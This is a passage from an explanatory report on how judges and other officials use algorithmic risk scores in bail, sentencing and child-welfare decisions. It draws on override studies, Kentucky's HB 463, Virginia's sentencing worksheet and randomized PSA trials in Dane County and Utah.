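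Chicago's 15 percent is so low that it suggests a policy disagreement. Judges set money bail for 98 percent of people charged with gun possession, while the tool recommended it in about 5 percent of those cases. Overrides on that scale come from a general view about guns rather than from anything unusual judges notice about each defendant, and a better score would not change that view.

High agreement can be equally hard to interpret, because a decision that matches the recommendation looks the same in the records whether the judge weighed the case or barely looked at it. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* draws on observers' notes from 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts, which use the PSA. Prosecutors asked to depart from the recommendation in 16 percent of cases, and judges mostly agreed, ordering more supervision. In 39 percent of the hearings, the observers saw at least one sign that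 the judge had given the case a reduced review.

### Judges who already decide by rule

Officials are most likely to agree with a score without being influenced by it when they already rely on the facts that go into it. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how well simple rules could reproduce the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County. Most people arrested there for misdemeanors now go free without a hearing. The study covers the more serious misdemeanor cases, such as domestic violence or a new charge during pretrial release. In these cases, a magistrate hears from both sides and chooses between a personal bond, which requires no money up front, and a secured bond, which does.

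The researchers used 22,361 cases from 2020 to early 2025. For each magistrate, they built decision trees that predicted each decision from the answers to at most five yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the person is 24 or younger, and the next whether they have more than one earlier warrant. Many trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so they collected every tree that fit nearly as well as the best one. Each magistrate's best tree matched between 61 and 99 percent of that magistrate's decisions, with a median of 78 percent.

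The researchers then removed the cases that none of a magistrate's good trees predicted correctly, about 18 percent of the total, and built new trees for the rest. The new trees matched at least 85 percent of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This result overstates how well the trees fit, because removing the cases that no tree explained was bound to improve it. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, so someone who predicted a refusal every time would be right almost as often. However, the trees had to predict both grants and refusals correctly, and some did this well. For one magistrate, the average of the tree's success rates on grants and on refusals was 93 percent.

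The person's age was an important factor for all 21 magistrates. The number of earlier warrants was important for 19, and a new charge during pretrial release for 15. The PSA gives points for youth, missed court dates and pending charges, which largely overlap with these factors. A magistrate who weighs these facts in the same direction as the PSA would often agree with it without seeing it.

The study does not test that directly. Its listed inputs include no risk score, and the county's pretrial agency gives magistrates a release recommendation before the hearing, so some of the regularity could come from the agency's advice. The study does show that bail decisions can be quite predictable from a few recorded facts, and predictable decisions will match any score that uses those facts in a similar way.

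The magistrates did not all follow the same rule, though. In pairs of similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision about 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. For two of the magistrates, the trees predicted opposite decisions in 305 of the 326 cases where the person was 24 or younger, faced a charge of assaulting a family member and had at most one earlier warrant. Whatever a score recommended in those 305 cases, only one of the two would agree with it, even if neither had seen it.

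Judges vary widely in how often they follow risk scores. In Virginia, individual judges gave alternative sentences to between 7 and 85 percent of their low-risk offenders. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendations often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the grade of the charge. This difference could account for much of the spread in agreement rates, so a judge with a low rate may be stricter about old convictions without objecting to the use of scores.

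In Harris County, the departure rate also depends heavily on which cases are counted. Before the 2019 reform, magistrates nearly always set bail from a fixed schedule that started at $500 for a misdemeanor and rose with the charge and the person's record. The high departure rate in the table dates from that period, so in many of those overrides magistrates were following the schedule. Under the current system, a magistrate who agrees with the pretrial agency that someone should be released can sign a personal bond without a hearing. Manchanda and colleagues excluded these cases, which cut their data from 64,803 cases to 30,159. That made sense for a study of how magistrates decide at hearings, but an agreement rate based on the remaining cases would omit more than half of the decisions, all of them agreements.

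### What an override log should record

Many agencies could learn more from their own decisions if they kept better records. California Courts (2024) lists some of the bail information the state's courts must publish, including the name of the risk tool, release rates by race, gender and offense type, and the share of released people who come to court. Such totals help in monitoring a system as a whole, but they cannot show which decisions departed from a recommendation, or why.

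An override log can show how often officials depart from the score if it covers every scored case, not only the overrides. The table shows what one entry might contain for the hotline report about a filthy apartment, where the removal score was 18 and the screener wanted to close the case.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The official's choice before seeing the score | Close the report |
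| Everything the official was shown, and the tool's version | Score of 18, mandatory flag, first AFST |
| The action recommended, and by whom | Investigate, under the county's rules |
| The final decision | Close the report |
| Any law or shortage that limited the choice | None |
| The main fact behind the decision | School has no concerns about the child |
| Whether the score already uses that fact | No |
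| Who asked for or approved the override | Supervisor approved |

The most valuable entry is the choice an official makes before seeing the score, because it lets the agency count how often officials then move toward or away from the recommendation. These counts are still an imperfect measure of influence, since experienced screeners may anticipate the score and people who have written down an answer may be reluctant to change it.

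Officials' written reasons for departing from a score are informative only if they are specific. Garrett and Monahan report that Kentucky's judges had to explain in writing why they imposed cash bail on lower-risk defendants, and that some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". The Harris County magistrates often wrote more. Manchanda and colleagues read the files on 100 decisions that their decision trees could not explain, and every one involved a mistake on the form, a record from another county or a detail of the case that the data lacked. One magistrate had released a man who missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. A PSA would give that man points for the missed date, so a note like this shows an official using information that the score lacks. Another form had the boxes for both kinds of bond checked, an error that an electronic log could prevent.

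A log can also change the behavior it records. Harris County magistrates must give reasons for a secured bond but not for a personal bond, so a secured bond takes more work. In the Virginia survey, six in ten judges thought more low-risk offenders would get alternative sentences if judges had to justify each refusal in writing. Two-thirds opposed the idea, and one estimated that it would add 3 to 10 minutes to each sentencing. If officials must explain only their overrides, some will agree with the score to save time. An agency could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including agreements, which would also show how often officials thought about the case before agreeing.

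## Comparing decisions before and after a score, and on either side of a cut-off

Agencies sometimes accidentally create the comparisons that researchers need to measure a score's influence. When a court adopts a score on a particular date, its earlier decisions show how its judges behaved without one. When a rule sets a cut-off between scores of 13 and 14, the people just on either side are very similar, so a sudden difference in how judges treat them may come from the rule.

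### What each comparison assumes

Comparing decisions before and after a risk score is introduced shows the score's effect only if nothing else that matters changed at the same time. Suppose police in a county arrest 1,000 people a year. Judges release 80 percent of the 300 who face minor charges and half of the 700 who face more serious ones, so the overall release rate is 59 percent. The county then adopts a risk score and, in the same month, tells police to ticket people for minor offenses instead of arresting them. Judges now see only the 700 serious cases and still release half. The overall release rate falls to 50 percent, so the score appears to have made judges harsher, even though they treat serious cases as they did before.

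A comparison group can remove some of these errors. Suppose a new score covers felonies but not misdemeanors. Release rates rise from 40 to 52 percent for felonies and from 70 to 75 percent for misdemeanors. The 5-point rise for misdemeanors presumably has some other cause, so researchers subtract it and attribute the remaining 7 points to the score. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the score. It fails if another reform affects only one group.

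Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Release rates normally fall gradually as scores rise. If they fall by one or two percentage points with each step up the scale, but by 12 between 13 and 14, where a rule changes, the rule probably caused most of the larger drop. This assumes that nothing else changes abruptly there and that nobody adjusts scores to move people across the cut-off. A pretrial officer who feels sorry for a defendant with a 14 might accept weak proof of a job to bring him down to 13, and the people on either side would then no longer be alike.

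Even a sound estimate from a cut-off applies only to people whose scores are near it. High scores might make judges more cautious while middling scores have no effect, and a comparison at a cut-off in the middle of the scale would then wrongly suggest that judges ignore the score.

Neither comparison can separate the effects of changes that happen at the same time or at the same cut-off. When Allegheny County introduced the AFST in 2016, screeners got a score, a mandatory flag and new training at about the same time, so any of the three could have caused a later change in their decisions.

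### Kentucky's House Bill 463

Kentucky's jails and prisons filled up between 2000 and 2010, and the legislature responded with House Bill 463 (HB 463), which took effect on June 8, 2011. The law required judges to consider the risk rating, which had been optional before. It made release without money bail the default for people rated low or moderate, though a judge could still set money bail by giving a reason. It made no recommendation about people rated high.

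Kentucky is a good place to study such a law because one agency handles pretrial services in all 120 counties. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer phones a judge and describes the person and the alleged offense. The judge decides in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) compared trends in the state's bail decisions before and after the law. Judges considerably changed the bail they set, but the share of low- and moderate-risk people who got out of jail rose by only 4 percentage points. Missed court dates and new arrests also increased. Judges then gradually returned to their old bail-setting habits.

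Releasing more people should increase missed court dates, but four more releases per 100 defendants cannot add many. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that 79 percent of people released before trial in Kentucky come to court, as do 63 percent of those at the highest risk of missing it. If the four extra people behaved like others released in the state, they would add about one missed court date per 100 defendants. If they behaved like the highest-risk group, they would add one or two. Some of the increase may instead come from people who would otherwise have paid for their release but, after the law, had no money to lose by missing court.

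A single figure for the state also hides large local differences. Judges in some places changed their practice much more than judges in others, despite having the same law and the same tool. The average could be the same whether every judge followed the recommendation to a small extent or some followed it closely and others ignored it.

Kentucky later began to release some low-level arrestees automatically, with no bail. These releases did not depend on a judge agreeing with a recommendation, so the program gives a sense of how much judges' discretion matters. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it cut the total hours arrestees spent in detention by 43 percent. The share who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in arrests could be due to chance. The program covered less serious cases than HB 463 did,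 so the two results are not directly comparable.

### The same score with a new recommendation

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so a change in decisions could come from either. Kentucky judges already had access to the risk ratings before HB 463, which added a recommendation. Albright (2025) used this sequence in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to isolate the recommendation's effect.

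The tool, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, had 12 yes-or-no questions, and the answers added up to a total between 0 and 24 points. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Suppose a man had another charge pending, which added 7 points, and a missed court date, an earlier misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug abuse, which added 2 points each. His total of 13 would make him a moderate risk. If the officer could not verify that he had a job or other means of support, he would get one more point and become a high risk. Judges heard only the label, so they could not tell whether a moderate-risk defendant had 6 points or 13.

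After June 2011, judges received a recommendation to release defendants without money bail if they scored below 14 points, and no recommendation if they scored 14 or more. The choice of cut-off was political. About 90 percent of cases fell below it, but judges had previously released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent of cases. A legislature that wanted to keep the release rate the same would have used the same scores but set the cut-off at 4.

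Albright analyzed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 18, 2011, when the state last changed how it calculated the score, to the end of June 2013, just before it switched to the PSA. HB 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Because this creates the problem in the example of the 1,000 arrests, she left out the offenses that the new citation rule covered.

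She then compared people with low or moderate ratings, who gained a recommendation, with people rated high, who did not. Before the law, judges released 31 percent of the first group without requiring money. The recommendation appeared to raise that share by about 15 percentage points, or about half. The share rose at every score from 0 to 13, while decisions about high-risk people hardly changed. The two groups had followed similar trends before June 2011, which supports the comparison, but the data cover less than three months before the law, a short time in which to detect whether the groups were already diverging.

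This larger effect is compatible with Stevenson's small rise in releases, because people who owe money bail often pay it. If 15 more people in every 100 are released without having to pay, but only four more get out of jail, then roughly 11 of the 15 would have paid bail and been released anyway. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different cases and years. Because the two effects can differ this much, a study of a score's influence should report both what the judge ordered and whether the person got out of jail.

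### Separating the recommendation from the label

The law also made judges consider the risk rating, so some of the 15 points could come from judges who had not asked for it before. To account for this, Albright compared people just below and just above each of the tool's two cut-offs. The table shows how much more often those just below were released without money bail.

| Cut-off | What changes there | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
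|---|---|---|---|
| Between low and moderate | The label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Between moderate and high | The label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The 12.7-point gap overstates the recommendation's effect. A person who scores 14 instead of 13 loses the recommendation but also gets a worse label. People just above the line are more likely to have an earlier felony conviction (about 60 percent, compared with 40 percent just below it), and judges may respond to that. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

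That subtraction would be enough if judges had used the labels equally in both periods. This can be checked at the lower cut-off, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, so the label's effect before the law was about 80 percent of its effect afterward. Albright takes this to mean that judges used the labels in about 80 percent of cases before the law.

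The remaining 20 percent could account for part of the 6.2 points. If the whole gap of 6.5 points before the law came from the label, which judges used in 80 percent of cases, then the label's full effect was 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. The extra use of labels after the law would then have added a fifth of that, or 1.6 points:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − (0.2 × effect of the label)

The effect of the label lies between 0 and 8.1 percentage points, so the effect of the recommendation lies between 4.6 and 6.2. Judges released only 16 percent of people with a score of 14 without money bail, so the recommendation increased such releases by about 30 to 40 percent. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), reported a 50 percent increase for these borderline cases and also found that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score.

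The range from 4.6 to 6.2 is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 80 percent were exact. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points could easily be due to chance, and the figures from before the law are based on few cases. The other comparison also gave a larger effect, 10.1 points, for people with a score of 13. According to both methods, the recommendation made judges more lenient, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

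Albright also looked at people arrested for a misdemeanor who had a score of 0, with no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending charges. After the law, the share of these people whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. A judge who hears those facts over the phone learns almost nothing from the words "low risk", so new information about risk can hardly explain the increase.

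### Less blame for a lenient mistake

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a lenient mistake. Judges risk more blame for the people they release than for those they jail. If a judge follows the legislature's recommendation to release someone and the release turns out badly, some of the blame falls on the legislature.

In her model, a judge weighs that blame against the harm of keeping someone in jail. Suppose the judge believes that a man has a 20 percent chance of missing court or being arrested again, and that she would take 10 units of blame if she released him and he did. The expected blame for releasing him without bail is 0.2 × 10, or 2 units. If she asks for money, there is a 50 percent chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, and she counts jailing him as 3 units of harm. The expected harm of money bail is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 units,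 so she asks for money.

The recommendation lowers the blame for a bad release from 10 units to 6. The judge still thinks the risk is 20 percent, so the expected blame for releasing the man is now 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 units, and she lets him go without bail.

If she had anchored on the score, her estimate itself would have fallen, perhaps from 20 to 14 percent, and she would have released him for that reason. But HB 463 gave judges no new number to anchor on, because the score's formula and the meaning of its labels stayed the same. If the score affected judges only through their estimates of risk, those who already knew the label should have decided as they had before. We can therefore learn little about the effect of a recommendation like Kentucky's from the laboratory experiments that altered scores, or about whether judges anchor on scores from Albright's results.

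The gaps at the lower cut-off, where only the label changes, are closer to what the experiments studied. A person with a score of 5 was about 10 points more likely to be released without money than a person with a 6, although their risks were nearly the same. Even this gap may not be due to anchoring, because a judge who hears "moderate" can't know that the score is a 6 and may reasonably assume a typical moderate case, perhaps a 9 or 10. Telling judges the score might remove much of the gap.

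Some public cases fit the idea of shared blame. Albright describes calls to remove Milwaukee's district attorney after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. After bail reform in New York City, judges there often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it.

The New York example also suggests that some judges may have followed HB 463 because it was a statute and they thought they should do what the legislature wanted, whether or not it protected them from criticism. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason, although a couple of words to the officer on the phone were enough. Albright's data don't include judges' motives, and each of these explanations predicts more releases for low and moderate ratings and no change for high ones. Researchers could try to distinguish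 between them by checking whether elected judges respond more strongly as an election approaches, when they would have the most to fear from blame.

Recommendations may have large effects in other agencies too. Albright cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which uses a risk tool to help decide whom to detain. Release rates fell by half after the agency stopped the tool from recommending release. However, the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from removing the release recommendation.

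These results make it harder to interpret any study of a tool that provides both a score and a recommendation, such as a PSA report with a release grid. If judges release more people after seeing such a report, they may have learned something about risk, or they may feel safer from blame when releasing people they already considered low risk. A more accurate score could improve decisions by judges who want better information, but it would do little for judges who mainly want protection from blame, and they might follow a badly drawn grid as readily as a good one.

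### Virginia's sentencing score

Virginia's legislature voted to abolish parole in 1994, which would keep violent offenders in prison longer and cost more. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, lawmakers wanted to offset this cost by using a risk tool to keep some nonviolent offenders out of prison. The resulting worksheet covers drug, larceny and fraud offenses. Its purpose was to save money, so it would succeed if it reduced incarceration without increasing crime.

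Virginia's judges responded to the worksheet. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), an early version of the main study, found that people with higher scores got longer sentences than before, and people with lower scores got shorter ones. This supports the first laboratory prediction with evidence from real prison sentences.

The effect also appears at the cut-off for a low-risk result, where people just above it received sentences about 1.75 months longer than people just below it. The average sentence was 10.7 months, after the researchers capped the longest ones. Given the number of cases, the true difference could plausibly be as small as about five days or as large as more than three months. As in Kentucky, crossing the cut-off changes both the label and the recommendation, but Virginia has no earlier period with the label alone that could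 be used to separate their effects.

The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety. Total incarceration hardly changed, partly because longer sentences for some defendants offset shorter sentences for others.

A reshuffling like this could still have reduced crime, because people can't commit offenses in the community while they are in prison. Giving longer terms to the people most likely to reoffend, and shorter terms to the rest, should prevent some crimes without increasing total prison time. One reason this didn't happen is that judges often chose not to sentence young people more harshly. The worksheet gives points for youth because younger people reoffend more often, but many judges consider young people less to blame for the same offense.

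A judge may depart from the worksheet's result by giving an alternative sentence to a 20-year-old shoplifter who has a short record and is above the cut-off only because of his age. If the shoplifter steals again, the score will seem to have predicted better than the judge. But the judge may have agreed that he was likely to reoffend and still thought prison too harsh for a 20-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that such departures were systematic and suggest that judges had goals other than predicting crime. Researchers who count every such case as a prediction error will therefore underestimate how well judges assess risk.

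The conflict also reduces what any score can achieve, because age is one of the most useful facts for predicting new offenses. Judges who refuse to count it against young people lose a large part of the score's advantage over their own judgment. A legislature could remove age from the worksheet, which would make the score fit judges' values better but predict less well, or keep age and accept that judges will often override the result for young people.

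Even if judges had followed the scores closely, the effect might have been small. According to the Washington Informer, Stevenson and Doleac point out that risk predictions explain very little of the variation in who reoffends. Prediction is especially hard in this group because the worksheet covers only people convicted of similar nonviolent offenses. A tool that scored a more varied group would have many easy comparisons to make, such as between a 70-year-old leaving prison after 40 years and a 19-year-old with a drug conviction.

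Judges also appeared to use the Virginia scores less over time. There was a similar decline in Kentucky, although the two states used different tools for different decisions. Judges may rely on the score less because they keep seeing cases in which it seems wrong, such as a low-risk offender who returns within months. Laboratory participants who received this kind of feedback also moved away from the score. Or they may pay more attention to a tool shortly after training, when colleagues are discussing it, than five years later, when it has become routine. In either case, a study of a tool's first year will overstate its lasting influence.

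### A label in Florida and a starting date in Texas

Judges in Broward County, Florida, receive scores from COMPAS, the tool whose scores researchers altered in the laboratory. It labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia Business School, compared people on either side of these boundaries, whose risks were almost the same but whose labels differed. He found that the label changed what happened to them in court, and Albright cites this finding as agreeing with her own results.

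Broward judges could see the number as well as the label, unlike Kentucky judges. A judge who can see the numbers knows that 4 and 5 are adjacent, so a sudden difference in treatment is harder to justify as a reasonable guess about what "medium" means. The labels themselves seem to have had some influence on decisions. The comparison covers only people near a boundary between labels, though, and it can't show whether judges would have treated a 9 and a 10 differently, because both are labelled "high".

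Researchers can also use such cut-offs to test whether jail itself changes what people do later, because similar people on either side spend different amounts of time in jail.

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) uses the date a large Texas county introduced a risk score as a cut-off, comparing people booked into jail just before it with people booked just after. Once judges had the score, they released more people without requiring money, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial. Poorer defendants accounted for most of the change. Violent offenses before trial did not increase, though the study found weak signs of a small rise in nonviolent ones.

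The Texas comparison divides cases by date, so it includes people with every score. Gradual trends also distort it less than they would a comparison of whole years, because crime, jail crowding and the local mix of cases seldom change much in a few weeks. But the comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed on that date. An order from the chief judge to use less money bail, issued with the new score, would produce the same results even if nobody read the scores.

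The effect on poorer defendants makes sense whatever caused the change, since money bail mostly detains people who can't pay it. Two defendants might have the same low score and the same $500 bail, but only one can pay it. That defendant goes home and the other stays in jail. If a judge now releases both without asking for money, the outcome changes much only for the defendant who couldn't pay.

The Texas estimate describes judges who had just started using a score. In Kentucky and Virginia, the early effect weakened as judges became familiar with the tools, so a county that adopted a score because of these results should check its own decisions again a few years later.

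## Giving the score to judges in some cases and not others

A court can measure a score's influence by randomly choosing, with a coin toss for example, which cases judges see with a score. The cases without one show how often judges would have agreed with the score anyway. Both groups of cases go through the same courtroom in the same months, so a new law or a crowded jail affects them equally. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on the charge or the defendant's record, any difference in seriousness between the groups is due to chance and tends to shrink as the number of cases grows.

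### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only when the case number was even. This rule substituted for a coin flip. A court employee numbered the cases in order as they came in, and prosecutors could not steer a case toward a particular number because only that employee knew which was next.

The printout showed the three scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. According to Danser and colleagues, the lawyers received it too. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of giving all this information to the commissioner and the lawyers. A commissioner who set a cash bond because he noticed an old missed court date on the printout would count as influenced by the PSA, even if he ignored the scores.

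The allocation ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 12 months of cases, with a year of follow-up for each. It includes only each person's first case, which leaves 948 cases with the PSA and 943 without. The table shows the results, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published counts.

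| Result | Without PSA | With PSA | Difference in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 (−4.3 to 3.5) |
| Cash bond up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% | −0.3 (−3.4 to 2.8) |
| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% | 0.7 (−2.2 to 3.6) |
| Missed court date | 29.3% | 29.7% | 0.5 (−3.6 to 4.6) |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to 3.4) |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% | 1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) |

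*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same trial, divides the decisions by what the PSA recommended and finds an effect that these averages hide. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, commissioners gave one in 85 percent of cases without the printout and 89 percent with it. When it recommended a cash bond, they set one in 43 percent of cases without the printout and 52 percent with it. These two shifts almost cancelled out in the total number of signature bonds. The printout raised agreement with the recommendation from 69.9 to 75.5 percent, an increase of 5.6 points, with an interval from about 2 to 10.

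This fits the laboratory prediction that decisions move toward the score while the overall rate barely changes, but the movement was limited. Commissioners departed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they could not see it, and showing them the printout reduced those departures by about a fifth.

The final report on the trial, by Danser and colleagues, found the same pattern in the full data. With the PSA, people with higher scores generally got cash bonds more often, and the highest scores led to larger amounts, while lower scores had the opposite effect. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the share given a cash bond of $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 percent, while the share given a larger one hardly changed. The trial found no significant difference in new arrests (28 percent with the PSA and 27 percent without), missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail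 or measures of racial fairness.

### What the comparison may miss

The PSA may influence commissioners more than the trial suggests, because they can learn from the printouts. A commissioner who sees the PSA in half of his cases soon notices that it gives a lot of weight to recent missed court dates, and he may start asking about them in the other half. His decisions without the printout then move closer to what the PSA would recommend. This shrinks the difference between cases with and without the printout, even though the PSA now affects more of his decisions.

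Imai and colleagues assume that the printout in one case does not affect decisions in another, and they report evidence consistent with this. Keeping only each person's first case helps, because the commissioner can't be remembering a score from that person's earlier arrest. But the commissioner could still learn a general lesson from the scores and apply it to everyone. Researchers could check for this by comparing the odd-numbered cases with decisions from before the trial, or they could give the score to some courts and not others.

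Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding cases with and without the PSA. If only one judge takes part, adding cases makes the estimate for that judge more precise, but it doesn't show how a colleague who trusts scores more, or never reads them, would respond. This matters for any county that hopes to copy the Dane County result, because judges in different parts of Kentucky responded very differently to the same law.

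The trial varied whether the commissioner saw the PSA, but not its contents. No printout contained a false score, so we can't tell whether commissioners were anchoring on the score or learning something useful from it. The results also can't show directly how commissioners would respond to a different grid. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) addresses that problem by using the Dane County data to look for new scoring and recommendation rules that might improve on the existing ones and remain just as easy to understand.

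### Sorting defendants by what they would do

An average effect on decisions can't show whether the decisions improved. A useful score would lead to more signature bonds for people who don't need a cash bond, and more cash bonds for people whom cash would keep out of trouble. Imai and colleagues tried to find out whether the PSA did this.

They first divided defendants into three kinds by what each would do under either decision. "Safe" defendants would come to court whatever the commissioner decides. "Preventable" defendants would miss court on a signature bond but not on a cash bond, and "risky" defendants would miss court either way. Nobody can tell which kind a defendant is, because each receives only one decision, but researchers can estimate how common each kind is among similar people.

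Suppose that, among people with the same age, charge and record, 30 percent of those on signature bonds miss court, compared with 20 percent of those on cash bonds. Then about 20 percent of the group are risky, the 10 percent who account for the difference are preventable, and the remaining 70 percent are safe. The researchers count each person in the group as 0.7 of a safe case, 0.1 of a preventable one and 0.2 of a risky one. They do the same for people with other records, add up the fractions, and check how the printout changed decisions for each kind of case.

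The calculation assumes that a cash bond never causes someone to miss court or commit a crime, which could be false if raising the money leaves a family desperate. It also assumes that commissioners have no further information that predicts what the person will do. In Dane County they often had such information, because defense lawyers told them about jobs and relatives. Imai and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that this hidden information existed, and varied how strongly it was linked to both the decision and the outcome. The results were broadly similar, although those for women became very uncertain.

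For missed court dates, an estimated 67 percent of cases were safe and 20 percent were risky. In another 6 percent, a cash bond of up to $1,000 would have prevented the missed date, and in the remaining 7 percent only a larger bond would have. For violent arrests, an estimated 90 percent or more of cases were safe.

Overall, the PSA had little effect on decisions about any of these kinds of case, apart from weak signs of harsher decisions for people at risk of violence. The subgroup results were more interesting:

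- Women seemed to get more signature bonds, but this was true of safe and risky women alike, so the PSA did not appear to help commissioners tell them apart. The raw counts show a rise from 79 to 84 percent, with an interval from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 12.
- For men, signature bonds fell from 74 to 72 percent, which could easily be chance. The decisions that became harsher mostly concerned men at risk of a violent arrest, as the designers of the PSA would want.
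- The gap between men and women with the same estimated risk widened. The researchers found no clear effect on racial differences among men, and had too few women to test for one.
- People aged 29 to 35 seemed to get harsher decisions, and those aged 46 or over more lenient ones.

Only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women, and very few of them were arrested for violence. Researchers who look at sex, race and age for three outcomes will also find some patterns by chance. Imai and colleagues call these results suggestive, and a county should not change its policy because of them.

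### Whether the decisions became more accurate

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked a simpler question that takes fewer assumptions to answer. They count a decision as correct if it gives a signature bond to someone who would stay out of trouble on one, or a cash bond to someone who would not. This is hard to measure because nobody knows how the people given cash bonds would have behaved on signature bonds.

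Random allocation gets around this. If each group has 1,000 defendants, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, perhaps 700, because chance formed the groups. If 500 of them get signature bonds without the PSA and 520 with it, the number who get needless cash bonds falls from 200 to 180. The fall would still be 20 if the 700 were 650 or 750.

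As D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a court can make this comparison with two figures that it already has. If both kinds of error count equally, and both figures are shares of all cases, then:

change in error rate = 2 × change in the share released who then fail − change in the share released

"Released" here means given a signature bond. In Imai and colleagues' published counts, the share of people released fell by 0.39 points with the PSA, and the share released and then arrested again fell by 1.07 points. The error rate for new arrests therefore fell by a little under 2 points. That could be chance, since the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of more than 5.

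Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' records, which should give a more precise answer, and again found no significant improvement for any of the three outcomes. When they looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended a cash bond, they found no sign that commissioners got better at overriding it for the right people. They used a slightly updated version of the interim file, in which 18 percent of people missed court, compared with 29 percent in the earlier paper. That is a large difference for a slight update, so the figures on missed court dates deserve some caution.

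### How the PSA would have done alone

Judges made every decision in the trial, but the researchers knew the PSA's recommendation in each case, so they could calculate bounds on how well it would have performed alone.

In the cases without a printout, following the PSA would have meant cash bonds for 195 people to whom the commissioner gave signature bonds, and signature bonds for 89 people for whom he set cash. The researchers could see how the 195 behaved, but not how the 89 would have behaved on signature bonds. If, for example, 140 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, following the PSA would have added 140 needless cash bonds. It would have removed at most 89, so there would have been at least 51 more needless cash bonds than under the commissioner's decisions.

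Ben-Michael and colleagues used this kind of reasoning and combined data from both halves of the trial to narrow the limits. They found that following the PSA alone would have led to many more needless cash bonds than the commissioner set, whether or not the commissioner had the printout. They also report that following the PSA alone would have led to more errors overall for missed court dates and violent arrests. A large language model they tested on the same cases also did worse than the commissioner.

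However, the result partly depends on the county's grid, which recommended cash bonds for 36 percent of people, while commissioners set them for about 25 percent. If the county had kept the same scores but reserved cash bonds for the highest ones, the PSA would have made fewer needless recommendations. The measure also favors leniency when the outcome is rare. If all errors count equally, giving everyone a signature bond would be wrong only for the roughly 6 percent who are arrested for violence, so almost any rule that sets more cash bonds will look worse. A county that considers one violent crime as bad as 20 needless bonds might judge the same recommendations differently.

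### The Utah trial

*Triage Score*, by Imai and colleagues, reports a larger trial that the same team ran in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties in Utah. The team randomly assigned defendants, rather than cases, to have the PSA shown or withheld, and each person stayed in the same group after any later arrest. The trial excluded people with out-of-state records that the software couldn't read. The analysis covers 9,855 cases, again only the first for each person.

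In the table, "released" means that the judge asked for no money. Each figure is a share of all cases in its column.

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release | Not released | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| No release | Released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| No release | Not released | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Utah judges were much stricter than the PSA, whereas Dane County commissioners were more lenient than it. Moving toward the recommendation in Utah therefore mostly meant releasing more people. Giving judges the score raised the release rate from 18.3 to 23.6 percent, an increase of about 5 points (interval roughly 4 to 7). Agreement with the recommendation rose by 6 points, almost exactly as in Dane County.

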